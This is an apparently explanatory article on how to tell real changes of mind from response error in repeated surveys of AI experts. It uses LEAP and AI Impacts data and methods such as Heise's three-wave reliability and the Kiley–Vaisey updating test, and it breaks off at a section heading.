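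Reminding panel members of their old answers can make their new answers steadier without making them better. If a reminder makes everyone move only half as far from their old answer, it halves real revisions as well as accidental ones. A 20-point change of belief then shows up as 10 points among half the noise, so it is no easier to detect than before, and the results understate how much members have changed their minds. A reminder is useful only if it removes a larger share of the noise than of the real change, for instance by helping people remember why they chose a number and how they read the question.

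A panel could test whether reminders anchor people or remove noise by showing a random half of its members their old answers. Real changes of belief should be about the same on average in both halves. If the reminded half has a smaller average revision, the reminder is probably anchoring people. If the average is the same but individual revisions are less scattered, the reminder is probably removing noise. The comparison is informative only when the average opinion has moved, because anchoring cannot shrink an average revision of zero.

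Another option is to collect a fresh answer first, then show the old one and ask the person to explain the difference or correct a mistake. This keeps the old answer from anchoring the new one, and the explanation helps identify slips and misreadings. But it takes more of the respondent's time, and after a few waves people may start looking up their old answers in advance.

LEAP members may look up their old answers anyway when the institute publishes its results. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York has put a milder prompt on a survey form, a note that a similar question last appeared in September 2025. Respondents who kept a copy of their earlier answers can check them, while the rest must rely on memory. The note doesn't anchor anyone directly, but the researchers can't know who checked.

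### Fixed dates and fixed distances

On the same New York Fed form, respondents divide 100% among ten ranges for the end of 2026, and again for the end of 2027. These are fixed-date questions, because the target date stays the same if they are repeated in a later survey. A fixed-horizon question is about a set length of time ahead, such as ten years from now, so its target date moves with every wave.

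If a question has a fixed date, a person's forecasts in different waves are all about the same outcome, so researchers can eventually check how accurate each one was. But the time remaining shrinks, so a forecast should often change even without news, and the question expires when the date arrives. Fixed-horizon questions, which ask in each wave about a period such as the next ten years, never expire and stay roughly equally hard. Researchers will prefer them if they want to know whether people now expect a more eventful ten years ahead than they did in earlier waves.

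Changes in fixed-horizon answers are harder to interpret as changes of mind because the end date moves with each survey. When the people Zhang and colleagues recontacted were first asked about the next ten years, in 2016, that period ended in 2026. By 2019, it ended in 2029. Someone who thought in both years that an event had a 20% chance of happening by 2026 and a 26% chance by 2029 would have raised their answer by 6 percentage points without changing their mind.

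Habit can have the opposite effect. If every recontacted person had repeated their 2016 answers exactly, the group's combined forecast for a 50% chance of machine intelligence would have moved from 2062 to about 2065, although nobody had decided it was further away. The forecast moved to 2076, so habit alone can't explain the shift, but it could account for about three of the fourteen years.

A panel can get some of the benefits of both designs by collecting forecasts for several dates at once. LEAP members gave the probability that AI will help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. Researchers can compare the forecasts for each date across waves. They can also estimate a person's forecast for another period, such as the next five years, by drawing a curve through that person's three answers, but they have to assume the curve's shape between the dates.

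### Old questions or new ones

Every repeated question takes the place of a new one. LEAP has room for 60 to 72 questions a year, with five or six in each of twelve surveys, so repeating everything from the first year would fill the second. Murphy and colleagues distinguish between recurring questions, which they intend to repeat once a year starting in the second year, and one-shot questions about unexpected events such as a new model or a policy dispute. A panel needs recurring questions to measure change and one-shot questions to react to such events. If a recurring question is asked once a year, a three-year panel collects at most three answers to it from each expert.

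Some questions also become outdated quickly. In the eighth wave, the median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI system would complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80% success. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that a system had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. The next annual repeat would come after the deadline. Broad questions with distant dates can be reused for longer, but it is often unclear how to settle them.

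### Questions that the panel will settle

No official statistic will show whether AI progress up to 2030 was slow or rapid. LEAP handles subjects like this with panel-resolved questions, in which the correct answer is whatever the panel's members say at a later date. In the first wave, members read long descriptions of three possible levels of AI capability at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take up to five days. In the rapid scenario, no human freelance programmer can outperform it, and it can finish years of research in days, weeks or months.

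Members then forecast what percentage of LEAP panelists in December 2030 would choose each scenario as the best match for AI progress. The average expert forecast 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. In the paper's first version, Murphy and colleagues reported these figures as the probabilities of the scenarios themselves. Readers objected that respondents had forecast vote shares, not probabilities. For example, a candidate whom pollsters expect to win 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning.

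A forecaster who wants to predict the share has to combine their own view of AI with a view of their colleagues:

expected share = (chance of rapid progress × share who would choose "rapid" in that case) + (chance of no rapid progress × share who would choose it anyway)

Three invented forecasters could give the same answer for very different reasons.

| Forecaster | Chance of rapid progress | Share choosing "rapid" if it happens | Share choosing it if not | Expected share | Chance that a majority chooses it |
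|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 20% | 75% | 10% | 23% | 20% |
| Ben | 5% | 80% | 20% | 23% | 5% |
| Carla | 35% | 60% | 3% | 23% | 35% |

Carla thinks rapid progress is seven times as likely as Ben does. Ben gets to 23% because he expects a fifth of his colleagues to see rapid progress where there is none. Anna expects either 75% or 10%, and her forecast of 23% is a weighted average of the two, so a forecast can be a result the forecaster thinks unlikely. That average is her best answer under squared error, the rule LEAP uses for single-number forecasts. If LEAP scored by absolute error, her best answer would be 10%.

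The institute accepted the criticism and, by early December 2025, had reworded the paper to report that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. It also defended the question, arguing that it can check and reward a forecast of a vote but not a personal opinion about which scenario came true. A stubborn member who will choose "rapid" whatever happens can still give useful information about what the others will conclude. The institute added that the paper's main findings rested on much other evidence, which is fair, since this was one of eighteen questions.

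The new wording describes the question correctly, but it doesn't show how respondents understood the question. At least one superforecaster on the panel later admitted misreading it. If others did too, the 23% mixes probabilities with vote shares. If the question were asked again, someone who read it correctly for the first time might revise their answer substantially without having changed their mind about AI.

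Even respondents who read the question correctly can change their answers without changing their view of AI. Suppose Anna reads the panel's published results and decides that her colleagues are more easily impressed than she had thought. She now expects 20% of them to choose "rapid" even without rapid progress, twice as many as before. Her answer rises from 23% to 31%, although her view of AI is the same. Answers also depend on who respondents think is on the panel. The question described the panel as 40% computer scientists and 10% economists, but among the experts who answered the first three waves the figures were 22% and 20%.

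Critics suggested asking members for their own probability of each scenario before asking about the vote. Nobody could score the personal probability, but it is the belief that a panel most needs to follow over time. For the AGI question in the eighth wave, the institute instead asked for the probability that more than half of panelists will agree. As the last column shows, Anna, Ben and Carla would give different answers to a question in that form, and those answers would match their own views of AI, but only because all three expect a majority to judge correctly. A forecaster who expects colleagues to withhold the label from a system that deserves it would still give a lower probability than they believe.

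### How payment for accuracy works, and where it stops

LEAP awards prizes for accuracy using proper scoring rules. A scoring rule is proper if people get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe. For probabilities, LEAP uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely and reports 70% can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Exaggerating their confidence by reporting 100% would raise their expected score to 0.30, and understating it by reporting 50% would raise it to 0.25.

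Percentile forecasts need a different penalty. The penalty per unit of error is three times as large for overestimating the 25th percentile as for underestimating it, and the reverse is true for the 75th. Forecasters therefore have nothing to gain by shifting either value away from what they believe. Prizes can still distort forecasts if most of the money goes to the top few performers, because an extreme forecast gives a better chance of first place and a bad score brings no extra penalty.

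These incentives are strongest for questions that resolve soon. A LEAP member can expect to collect a prize for a 2027 forecast while still on the panel. A prize for a 2040 forecast would arrive in 2041 at the earliest, and someone in 2025 who discounts future money at 10% a year would value $200 paid then at about $44. The member would also have to trust that the institute will still exist and know where to send the money.

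The institute ruled out scoring the question on AI's impact on society by 2040 because the answer is inherently subjective. It offered ten prizes of $200 for thoughtful written reasons across the first survey. This was the first question that LEAP repeated, so its first measured revisions come from forecasts that can never earn an accuracy prize. The forecasts may still be sincere, and people who write careful reasons will probably choose careful numbers too, but a member who wants to express hope or alarm about AI can do so without giving up an accuracy prize.

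The scoring method should also stay the same between waves. When LEAP members answered the scenario question, the institute had not yet chosen how to score questions that the panel settles. If members learn later that they can earn more by matching their peers, their answers may change for that reason alone.

### When the meaning changes and the words do not

The meaning of a question can change for the person answering it even when its wording, format and rewards stay the same. Psychologists call this response shift, and know it best from studies of illness. For example, a patient might rate her pain at 7 out of 10, go through something far worse, and a year later rate the same pain at 4 because her scale now has to cover the worse experience.

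The same could happen with "AGI". In 2020, someone might have used that name for a program that could converse, write code and pass professional exams. After using such programs every day, they may reserve it for one that can run a company. Their forecast for AGI would then move later even if they expected each capability to arrive when they had before, or somewhat sooner.

Precise definitions leave less room for this. For the eighth wave, the institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile human professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks of that kind, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. It tied the human standard to performance in 2025, so the standard will not rise as professionals get better with the help of AI. But a footnote to the institute's own summary defines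 AGI as a system that outperforms the *top* human on the vast majority of such tasks, and reusing that version in a later wave would raise the standard.

Respondents must also interpret the definition, deciding which tasks are economically useful and what it means to outperform someone at, say, managing a team. By 2028, they will also have to remember what professionals could do in 2025. Some readers of LEAP's slow scenario thought in 2025 that AI had already reached that level, while one critic thought the scenario described something close to AGI. If people can read the same text so differently at one time, one person's reading can also change over three years.

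Researchers could detect such movement with fixed examples, which survey methodologists call anchoring vignettes. In every wave, members would read the same short descriptions of imaginary AI systems and say whether each counts as AGI. One system might do any lawyer's or programmer's daily work at expert level but lose track of projects longer than a month. Another might handle those projects as well as the best human manager.

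Suppose a member says in the first wave that AGI will arrive in 2035, and in the second says 2042. If she counted the weaker system as AGI in the first wave but not in the second, at least part of the seven-year revision may reflect a change in what she means by AGI. Researchers can check by also asking her in both waves when she expects each system to exist. If she says 2035 for the weaker system and 2042 for the stronger one both times, the whole revision comes from her change in definition. If she still counts the weaker system as AGI but now expects it in 2042, she has probably changed her mind about AI.

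The method works only if members read the example cases in the same way each time. The meaning of "expert level" could shift just as the meaning of "AGI" does, so descriptions of particular feats are safer than descriptions of general ability. The cases also have to be ones on which people's definitions disagree, since a panel learns nothing from a system that every member accepts or every member rejects. Two or three cases would take several minutes of a survey that LEAP expects experts to finish in 30 to 40 minutes, so a panel could include them only for the few terms that matter most to its results.

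## Separating a change of mind from response error

Someone may answer a question differently on Monday and on Thursday, even when its wording, format and meaning stay the same. Statisticians measure this variation by the question's reliability, which is the share of the variance in answers that is not due to response error. Variance is the average squared distance of the answers from their mean, and its square root, the standard deviation, is roughly a typical distance from the mean. If a question has a reliability of 0.8, differences in belief account for 80% of the variance among forecasters' answers, and response error accounts for the other 20%.

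### Why two waves are not enough

The simplest version of the belief-plus-error model assumes that the errors in two waves are unrelated to each other and to anyone's beliefs, and that the answers are equally spread out in both waves. If σ² is the variance of the answers, R the reliability and r the correlation between the two waves, then

variance of revisions = 2σ²(1 − r)

part due to response error = 2σ²(1 − R)

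part due to changes in belief = 2σ²(R − r)

The reliability of a revision is the part due to changes in belief divided by the whole:

reliability of a revision = (R − r) / (1 − r)

If a question has a reliability of 0.8 and its answers correlate at 0.7 between waves, the reliability of the revisions is (0.8 − 0.7)/(1 − 0.7), so only a third of the variance in revisions reflects real changes in belief. A question that measures beliefs well can therefore measure changes in belief badly. Subtracting one wave from the other removes the lasting differences between optimists and sceptics, which are most of what the question measured well, but leaves the errors from both waves.

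Researchers can estimate σ and r from two waves, but not R. In the table below, forecasts have a standard deviation of 25 points and a correlation of 0.7 between waves, so revisions have a standard deviation of 19.4 points in every row.

| Reliability of the question | Typical change in belief | Typical error in a revision | Share of variance in revisions that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 points | 19.4 points | 0% |
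| 0.8 | 11.2 points | 15.8 points | 33% |
| 0.9 | 15.8 points | 11.2 points | 67% |
| 1.0 | 19.4 points | 0 points | 100% |

All four rows fit the same two-wave data. Given the correlation between waves, reliability can't be below 0.7, because beliefs can't be more than perfectly correlated and error only weakens the correlation between answers. Reliability could be anywhere from 0.7, which would mean nobody changed their mind, to 1, which would mean every revision was sincere.

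Even when researchers know the reliability, they can say little about one person. If the reliability is 0.8 and the group average has not moved, the best estimate for someone who raised a forecast by 20 points is that their belief rose by about 7. If changes and errors both follow a bell curve, the 95% range runs from a fall of 11 points to a rise of 25, and there is nearly a one-in-four chance that their belief fell.

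### Why extreme forecasters seem to moderate

Response error also makes people with extreme forecasts appear to become more moderate. In a panel with an average forecast of 40%, some of the members who answered 90% believe 90%, others believe 80% and answered too high, and a few believe 100% and answered too low. Because more people believe 80% than 100%, the errors in this group are mostly upward. When the members are asked again, their new errors are as likely to be downward as upward, so the group's average falls.

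Response error causes regression to the mean. If nobody's belief changes, the panel mean is 40% and the reliability is 0.8, the people who first answered 90% will average 40 + 0.8 × (90 − 40) = 80% the second time. Those who first answered 5% will average 12%. A reader could easily mistake this for alarmed experts calming down and sceptics beginning to worry.

If the two camps were really converging, the whole panel's answers would be less spread out in the second wave. If the movement is only response error, the spread stays the same, because new errors push other people to the extremes. The same pattern then appears in reverse, with people who answer 90% in the second wave having averaged 80% in the first.

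Response error can look like a change of mind when a study selects members for their extreme views. If researchers pick everyone whose first answer was above 80%, show them an essay arguing that AI progress will be slow, and ask again, the average will fall even if nobody reads the essay. They need a comparison group with equally high first answers that doesn't get the essay. But a reversal doesn't prove response error either, because people who overreact to news and later correct themselves produce the same pattern.

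### What averages can still show

Group averages are much more informative than individual revisions, because unrelated errors tend to cancel. The standard error of a mean change, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, is

√(2σ²(1 − r) / n)

where n is the number of matched respondents. With the same standard deviation of 25 points and correlation of 0.7, and with 264 people, as in LEAP's first repeated question, the standard error is 1.2 points. A rise of 3 points in the mean would be hard to put down to chance. For a single person, with a reliability of 0.8, response error alone would produce revisions of up to 31 points in either direction 95% of the time. Researchers who drew a new sample for each wave would need 880 people in each to measure the mean change as precisely as the panel does with 264.

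But this formula is valid only if one person's error is unrelated to another's. If a misprinted figure misleads everyone, or the survey opens two days after a major product launch, the errors are all in the same direction and averaging doesn't remove them. Suppose such shared errors typically shift the mean change by 3 points. The true standard error is then 3.2 points instead of 1.2, and a panel of 10,000 people would only reduce it to 3.0.

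Linking each member's answers across surveys doesn't remove an error that affects every member's revision. A panel could survey a random half of its members two or three weeks later than the rest, to see whether a particular week's excitement has affected the answers. It could also include a question on a subject where nothing has happened. If forecasts on that subject rise too, the panel's mood or its way of answering has probably changed.

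### Asking again within days

The most direct way to measure response error is to ask the same people the same question again before they have had time to change their minds. If beliefs stay fixed and the errors are unrelated, the correlation between the two sets of answers is the reliability. The error variance of a single answer is half the variance of the differences between each person's two answers.

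For example, 100 members answer a question twice, a week apart, and the differences between their two answers have a standard deviation of 14 points, or a variance of 196. A year later, the members' revisions have a standard deviation of 20 points, or a variance of 400. Error therefore accounts for 49% of the variance in the revisions (196 of 400), and changes in belief account for the other 51%.

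Remembered answers are the main threat to this method. If half of the members repeat their first answer from memory, the variance of the one-week differences falls from 196 to 98. The researchers would then conclude that 76% of the variance in the yearly revisions was real, when the correct figure is 51%. A longer gap weakens memory but also gives people more time to learn, and in AI even a week can bring important news.

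Some errors also last longer than a week but less than a year. A member who has just read a gloomy book may give gloomy answers in both the survey and the retest, then recover by the next annual wave. The gloom would look like a belief, and the recovery like a change of mind. Whether it was one depends on how long a state of mind must last to count as a belief, which statistics can't settle.

Retests also need fairly large samples. With 100 people, an estimated reliability of 0.8 has a margin of error of about ±0.07. If the correlation between annual waves is 0.7, real changes of mind could account for anywhere from about 10% to 57% of the variance in revisions.

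A panel can check for response error without waiting for a second survey by asking for the same belief in two ways within one survey. The median answers to LEAP's AGI question were an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it arrives by then, a first quartile of 2039. An expert who gave both answers would be implying a 0.8 × 0.25 = 20% chance of AGI by 2039. If the survey also asked directly for the probability by 2039, news could not explain a gap between the two answers. The different formats could, though, and an expert who notices the connection may calculate the second answer from the first.

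### Heise's three-wave method

In 1969, the sociologist David Heise showed how to estimate reliability from three ordinary waves, without a quick retest. His method relies on the fact that response error weakens the correlation between any two waves by the same proportion, however far apart they are, while changes in belief accumulate over time. If s₁₂ is the correlation between beliefs in waves 1 and 2, and s₂₃ the correlation between beliefs in waves 2 and 3, the three observed correlations are

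r₁₂ = R × s₁₂

r₂₃ = R × s₂₃

r₁₃ = R × s₁₂ × s₂₃

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves only the reliability:

R = r₁₂ × r₂₃ / r₁₃

If the correlations are 0.70 between neighbouring waves and 0.65 between the first and the last, the reliability is 0.70 × 0.70 / 0.65, or about 0.75. The correlation between the beliefs themselves in the first two waves is r₁₃/r₂₃, or 0.93, using the formula in *R/heise.R*, a file of code for the method. Beliefs therefore changed little between neighbouring waves, and only 18% of the variance in revisions to the answers reflects real changes of mind. Between the first wave and the third, that share is 30%, because beliefs had longer to change while the amount of error stayed the same.

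The third equation contains the method's strongest assumption, which statisticians call a Markov process: people's wave 3 beliefs depend on their wave 2 beliefs and on later influences, but not separately on their wave 1 beliefs. The method also assumes that errors are unrelated across waves and that reliability is the same in each. In 1970, David and James Wiley proposed a variant that instead keeps the amount of error constant, which makes more sense if opinions spread out over time. Valera's *Two Path Analytic Models of Test-Retest Reliability* applies both versions to 74 adults who took a test on a family planning method once before a training course and twice after it. A course can widen or narrow the differences in what people know, which changes reliability even if everyone answers just as carelessly as before.

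*Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* (1999) tested the method on real and simulated data. The estimates could vary greatly from sample to sample, especially when beliefs were unstable, and even small departures from the Markov assumption could bias them badly. The estimates in the example above are also sensitive to small differences. If the correlation between the first and third waves were 0.60 instead of 0.65, the estimated reliability would be 0.82, and the real share of the variance in revisions between neighbouring waves would rise from 18% to 39%. If the correlation were 0.70, the real share would be zero. A chance difference of 0.05 in a correlation is not unusual in a panel of 264 people.

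Memory can also bias this method's estimates. People remember last year's answer better than the one from two years ago, so memory raises the correlations between neighbouring waves most. If it raised both correlations from 0.70 to 0.73, the estimated reliability would rise from 0.75 to 0.82, and researchers would again mistake some response error for real change.

The opposite mistake is to count real change as error, which can happen when beliefs change for good reason and then change back. *Reliability and Stability Estimates for the GSS Core Items* (Hout and Hastings, 2012) applied Heise's model to 265 questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American adults that interviewed some people three times, two years apart. It found that 164 of the questions had a reliability of at least 0.70. *Reliability of the Core Items in the General Social Survey* (Hout and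 Hastings, 2016) found that questions about unemployment, hours worked and weeks worked were less reliable than most others about work. Hout and Hastings attribute this to the recession. People who had a job in 2008, lost it by 2010 and found another by 2012 could have answered correctly every time, but the method counts their second answer as an error. AI experts who raised their forecasts after a breakthrough and lowered them after a disappointing year would look unreliable for the same reason.

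Forecasts of AI are probably harder to report consistently than facts about one's own life. *Estimating Reliability in Cross-National Longitudinal Survey Measures* cites work by the sociologist Duane Alwin, who found average reliabilities of 0.85 for factual questions and 0.66 to 0.68 for others. If a forecasting question had a reliability of 0.67 and answers given a year apart correlated at 0.6, about 18% of the variance in revisions would come from real changes of mind.

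### A level and a trend for each person

Once a panel has several waves, researchers can fit a mixed model, which describes each person's answers with a starting level and a trend:

answer = person's level + (person's trend × time) + error

The model estimates everyone's levels and trends together and pulls each person's estimates towards the group's. The pull is strongest for people with few or erratic answers, so the model won't treat a single 30-point jump as a trend of 30 points a year. This is sensible when most large jumps are errors, but it also makes someone who really has changed their mind unusually fast look more like everyone else.

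Mixed models can handle missed waves and uneven gaps between waves, which is useful in a panel whose members come and go. But they treat any departure from a straight line as error, and people often change their minds suddenly.

| Member | Three answers | Best straight line | Departures from the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wavers | 30%, 50%, 40% | 35%, 40%, 45% | −5, +10, −5 |
| Changes once | 30%, 30%, 60% | 25%, 40%, 55% | +5, −10, +5 |

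The first member may have answered at random around 40%, while the second may have held one view for two years and then changed it because of a single event. Both members' answers depart from the line by the same amount, so the model estimates the same amount of noise for each. Researchers can add a step to the model at the date of a known event, but they must then decide which events to include, and they need more than LEAP's three yearly answers to tell a step from a trend.

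The usual model also assumes that errors are unrelated and equally large for everyone. Members who copy their old answers seem to have no trend and no error. This lowers the estimate of error for the whole panel, so ordinary variation in other members' answers looks more like changes of mind.

### Percentage points or log odds

All these methods need a scale for measuring change, and percentage points are often a poor choice for probabilities. A rise from 50% to 51% hardly matters, while a rise from 1% to 2% means the person now thinks the event is twice as likely. Analysts therefore often convert a probability p to its log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). On this scale, the rise from 50% to 51% is 0.04, and the rise from 1% to 2% is 0.70, about the same as a rise from 50% to 67%.

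Log odds match how probabilities should respond to evidence. Under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, evidence that is twice as likely if the event will happen as if it won't doubles the odds. This takes a forecaster at 50% to 67% and one at 1% to just under 2%. Both move by 0.69 in log odds, but in percentage points the first change is about 17 times as large. Log odds also have no upper or lower limit, which suits models with errors that can go either way. In percentage points, someone who believes 2% can answer up to 98 points too high but at most 2 points too low.

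Log odds exaggerate small response errors near 0% and 100%. Someone who believes 1.5% and rounds it to 1% in one wave and 2% in the next will seem to have changed as much as someone who moved from 50% to 67%. Answers of exactly 0% or 100% have infinite log odds, so analysts must replace them. If they replace 0% with 0.5%, a later rise to 5% counts as a change of 2.3 in log odds. If they replace it with 0.1%, the same rise counts as 4.0. A few members who type 0% to mean "very unlikely" can then dominate an estimate of how much the panel has changed. Analysts should check whether a result holds on both the probability and log-odds scales, and with different substitutes for 0% and 100%.

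### Are people unstable, or are the questions vague?

Political scientists have argued about the meaning of unstable answers since 1964, when Philip Converse examined interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many had switched sides on policy questions. On one question, whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, answers given four years apart correlated about as strongly as those given two years apart. If people had gradually changed their minds, the four-year correlation should have been lower. Converse concluded that a minority held firm opinions and that the rest, who had no real view, answered almost at random.

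In 1975, Christopher Achen reanalysed the same interviews and argued that people had stable opinions but that vague questions made it hard to turn those opinions into answers. After he corrected for response error, opinions looked highly stable. The errors were also only weakly related to education or interest in politics, although Converse's account implies that uninformed people should be by far the most erratic.

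The three correlations can't distinguish between these explanations. If all three are 0.35, it may be that 35% of people never change their answer and 65% answer at random, or that everyone has a fixed opinion and the question has a reliability of 0.35, which is also what Heise's formula gives. The size of individual changes is more informative. Converse's account predicts many exact repeats and many large changes, while Achen's predicts moderate variation in nearly everybody. This comparison is imperfect, because some people may repeat an answer they remember.

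AI experts know far more about their subject than the average voter knew about electric power, but few have had reason to estimate the probability of some event in 2040 before being surveyed. If Converse's account fits these experts, researchers should identify the panel members with settled views and be wary of everyone else's revisions. If Achen's does, researchers would do better to write clearer questions and combine several answers from each person.

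### Does the latest answer predict the next one best?

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, devised a test for whether changes last by comparing two accounts of how people answer. Under "active updating", people start from their previous answer and add whatever has influenced them since, so a change carries over into later answers. Under "settled dispositions", people have a fixed baseline and depart from it only temporarily.

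If someone answers 30% in the first wave and 50% in the second, active updating predicts 50% in the third, because the latest answer contains everything that came before. Settled dispositions predict 40%, because both answers are equally good clues to the baseline. Kiley and Vaisey combine the two in one equation:

expected third answer = α + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

The constant α absorbs any shift in the average, and β measures how well the first two answers predict the third. The test depends on φ (phi), the weight on the more recent answer. If dispositions are settled, both answers should be equally useful, which gives a φ of 0.5. A φ near 1 means the older answer adds almost nothing.

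They applied the test to 183 attitudes and behaviours in the General Social Survey from 2006 to 2014 and found no evidence of updating for 75 of them, about 40%. Most values of φ were between 0.5 and 0.6. One question asked whether a woman should be able to have a legal abortion after rape. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 changed their answer between the first two waves. If all these changes had been temporary, about half of these people, or 129, should have kept the new answer in the third wave, because the temporary answer was as likely to have come in the first wave as in the second. The actual number was 147, so there is evidence of lasting change in only about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample.

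Some exceptions make the test more believable. Confidence in the executive branch had a φ of 0.95 in the panel interviewed in 2008, 2010 and 2012, during which Barack Obama replaced George W. Bush. In the next panel, which fell entirely within Obama's presidency, φ was 0.57. All six questions on gay rights showed updating, at a time when political leaders were changing their positions on the subject. When Kiley and Vaisey combined related questions into scales, answers became more predictable but φ did not change, as expected if averaging removes error without affecting how long real changes last. This result suggests that AI panels could gain from asking several related questions.

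A low φ is still weak evidence that nobody changed their mind. Kiley and Vaisey point out that response error pushes φ towards 0.5 even when beliefs change permanently. The correlations of 0.70, 0.70 and 0.65 in the example for Heise's method give a φ of only 0.60, although Heise's model explains them with beliefs that carry over from each wave to the next. The test also can't separate response error from a sincere change of mind that later fades. And because the constant absorbs any shift shared by the whole group, the test would find no updating if every expert raised their forecast by 10 points after the same breakthrough.

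A follow-up, *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021), compared models of all three answers instead of predicting only the last. It analysed each question separately in each of the survey's three panels, which gave 536 cases. Models of settled dispositions fitted better in 71% of cases and models of active updating in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive. Only three questions favoured updating in every panel: reading a newspaper, going to a bar and having a gun at home. The gun question is a useful check because people who buy a gun usually still have it two years later. A model with only a fixed average, fixed differences between people and random error fitted 83% of the cases acceptably.

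Later work has questioned how far this result extends. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) uses six long-running panels and argues that short panels miss lasting changes after events such as major life transitions. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* suggests that the two sides disagree partly because they ask whether people change instead of how much. Across 609 questions from seven surveys in five countries, it finds that personal change is common but generally small.

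These surveys mostly cover values, politics and habits, and may be a poor guide to AI forecasts. AI changes between waves, as the presidency did between 2008 and 2010, so lasting revisions should be more common among AI experts than among people asked about abortion. LEAP can't test this until it has asked a question a third time, which would happen in 2027 on its yearly schedule.

### How much repeated probability judgments vary

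In *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2008), the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked 428 people eight questions about facts they were unlikely to know exactly, such as the percentage of the world's airports that are in the United States. Without warning, they then asked for a second, different guess, from some people immediately and from others three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. When the second guess came immediately, averaging improved accuracy about a tenth as much as adding another person's guess would have, and after three weeks it improved accuracy about a third as much.

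Averaging can help only if the two guesses have partly different errors. The percentage of airports had hardly changed in three weeks, and few people would have studied the subject in that time, so most of the difference between guesses was noise. The larger gain after three weeks also fits the idea that people remember a recent answer and rely on it. But Vul and Pashler told people to give a different guess, so their results can't show how often people would have repeated their answer if simply asked again.

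In *Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios*, Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues (2019) followed real forecasts for much longer. The investment company Vanguard surveyed a large group of its American clients every two months, and the researchers analysed 46,419 responses from 21 waves between February 2017 and June 2020. They then calculated, for about 2,000 people who had answered at least five times, how much of the variation in the answers came from lasting differences between people and how much from movements that everyone shared.

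| Forecast | Lasting differences between people | Shared movement over time | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock return over the next year | 47.5% | 5.0% | 48.5% |
| Probability that stocks fall by more than 10% in a year | 51.5% | 2.7% | 46.4% |
| Probability that the economy shrinks over three years | 45.4% | 5.1% | 50.7% |

The rows don't add up to exactly 100% because the first two shares overlap slightly. Shared movement was small even though the period included the March 2020 stock market crash, after which the average expected return fell by more than four percentage points. The remaining variation, about half of the total, includes both individual changes of mind and response error.

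Other results from the same survey suggest that much of this remainder was error. Investors stated the return they expected over the next year and also gave probabilities for five ranges of returns, from which Giglio and colleagues calculated a second expected return. The two measures correlated at only 0.49, although each person gave both answers within minutes. If the measures were equally reliable and their errors unrelated, error would make up 51% of the variance, about as much as the whole remainder. This comparison is rough because the five ranges were wide and may have added error. Departures from an investor's own average also didn't last, and an unusually high forecast in one wave barely helped predict whether the next would be unusually high.

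But investors' trades show that some of the changes were real. Among people who traded, those whose expected return had risen by one percentage point were about one percentage point more likely to have moved money into stocks. Pure response error would not predict these trades. Noise in a survey can also make beliefs look less important than they are. When Giglio and colleagues corrected for error by using each measure of expected return to check the other, the estimated effect of beliefs on the share of a portfolio held in stocks rose by more than 70%.

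There is no known published estimate of this kind for AI experts. LEAP's one repeated question can't provide one, because nine months is long enough for real changes of mind. The figures for investors don't transfer easily. LEAP's experts spend longer on each question and explain their answers in writing, which should reduce error, but they have no record of advanced AI's effects comparable to the century of stock returns an investor can look up. The institute could estimate the error by asking 100 randomly chosen experts to answer the same survey again a week or two later. Even at the full rate of $167 each, that would cost about $16,700.

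## What repeated surveys of AI experts have found

The longest record of expert opinion on AI doesn't link anyone's answers across the years. AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research project, has run four surveys since 2016 of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. The main question is when high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that outperform people at every task, will arrive. Respondents to the fourth edition answered in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results 21 months later, in September 2026. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the number of respondents in each edition. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, gives the years in which the combined forecast reaches 50%.

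| Edition | Respondents | Year of a 50% chance | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

Sarma and colleagues give 2060 for the 2022 edition, a difference too small to affect the pattern.

The forecast date moved only two years earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, described the forecast as about eight years shorter than in 2016, but that figure measures the time remaining until the date, and six of the eight years had passed between the surveys. The date then moved by 12 years between the 2022 and 2023 editions, and by another five between 2023 and 2024.

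For the 2016 edition, Grace's team fitted a probability curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%. People often call AI Impacts' dates medians, but they aren't the middle value of everyone's individual dates. When Zhang and colleagues reanalysed the 2016 answers using the median of the curves' parameters, the year fell from 2061 to 2058. This three-year change, caused by method alone, is larger than the change between the 2016 and 2022 editions.

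Averaging also lets people whose estimates are far from the middle move the group's date. Suppose three researchers put the chance of machine intelligence by 2047 at 5%, 50% and 80%, an average of 45%. If only the sceptic's estimate changes, from 5% to 20%, the average reaches 50% and the group's date becomes 2047.

### Why the four dates don't show anyone changing their mind

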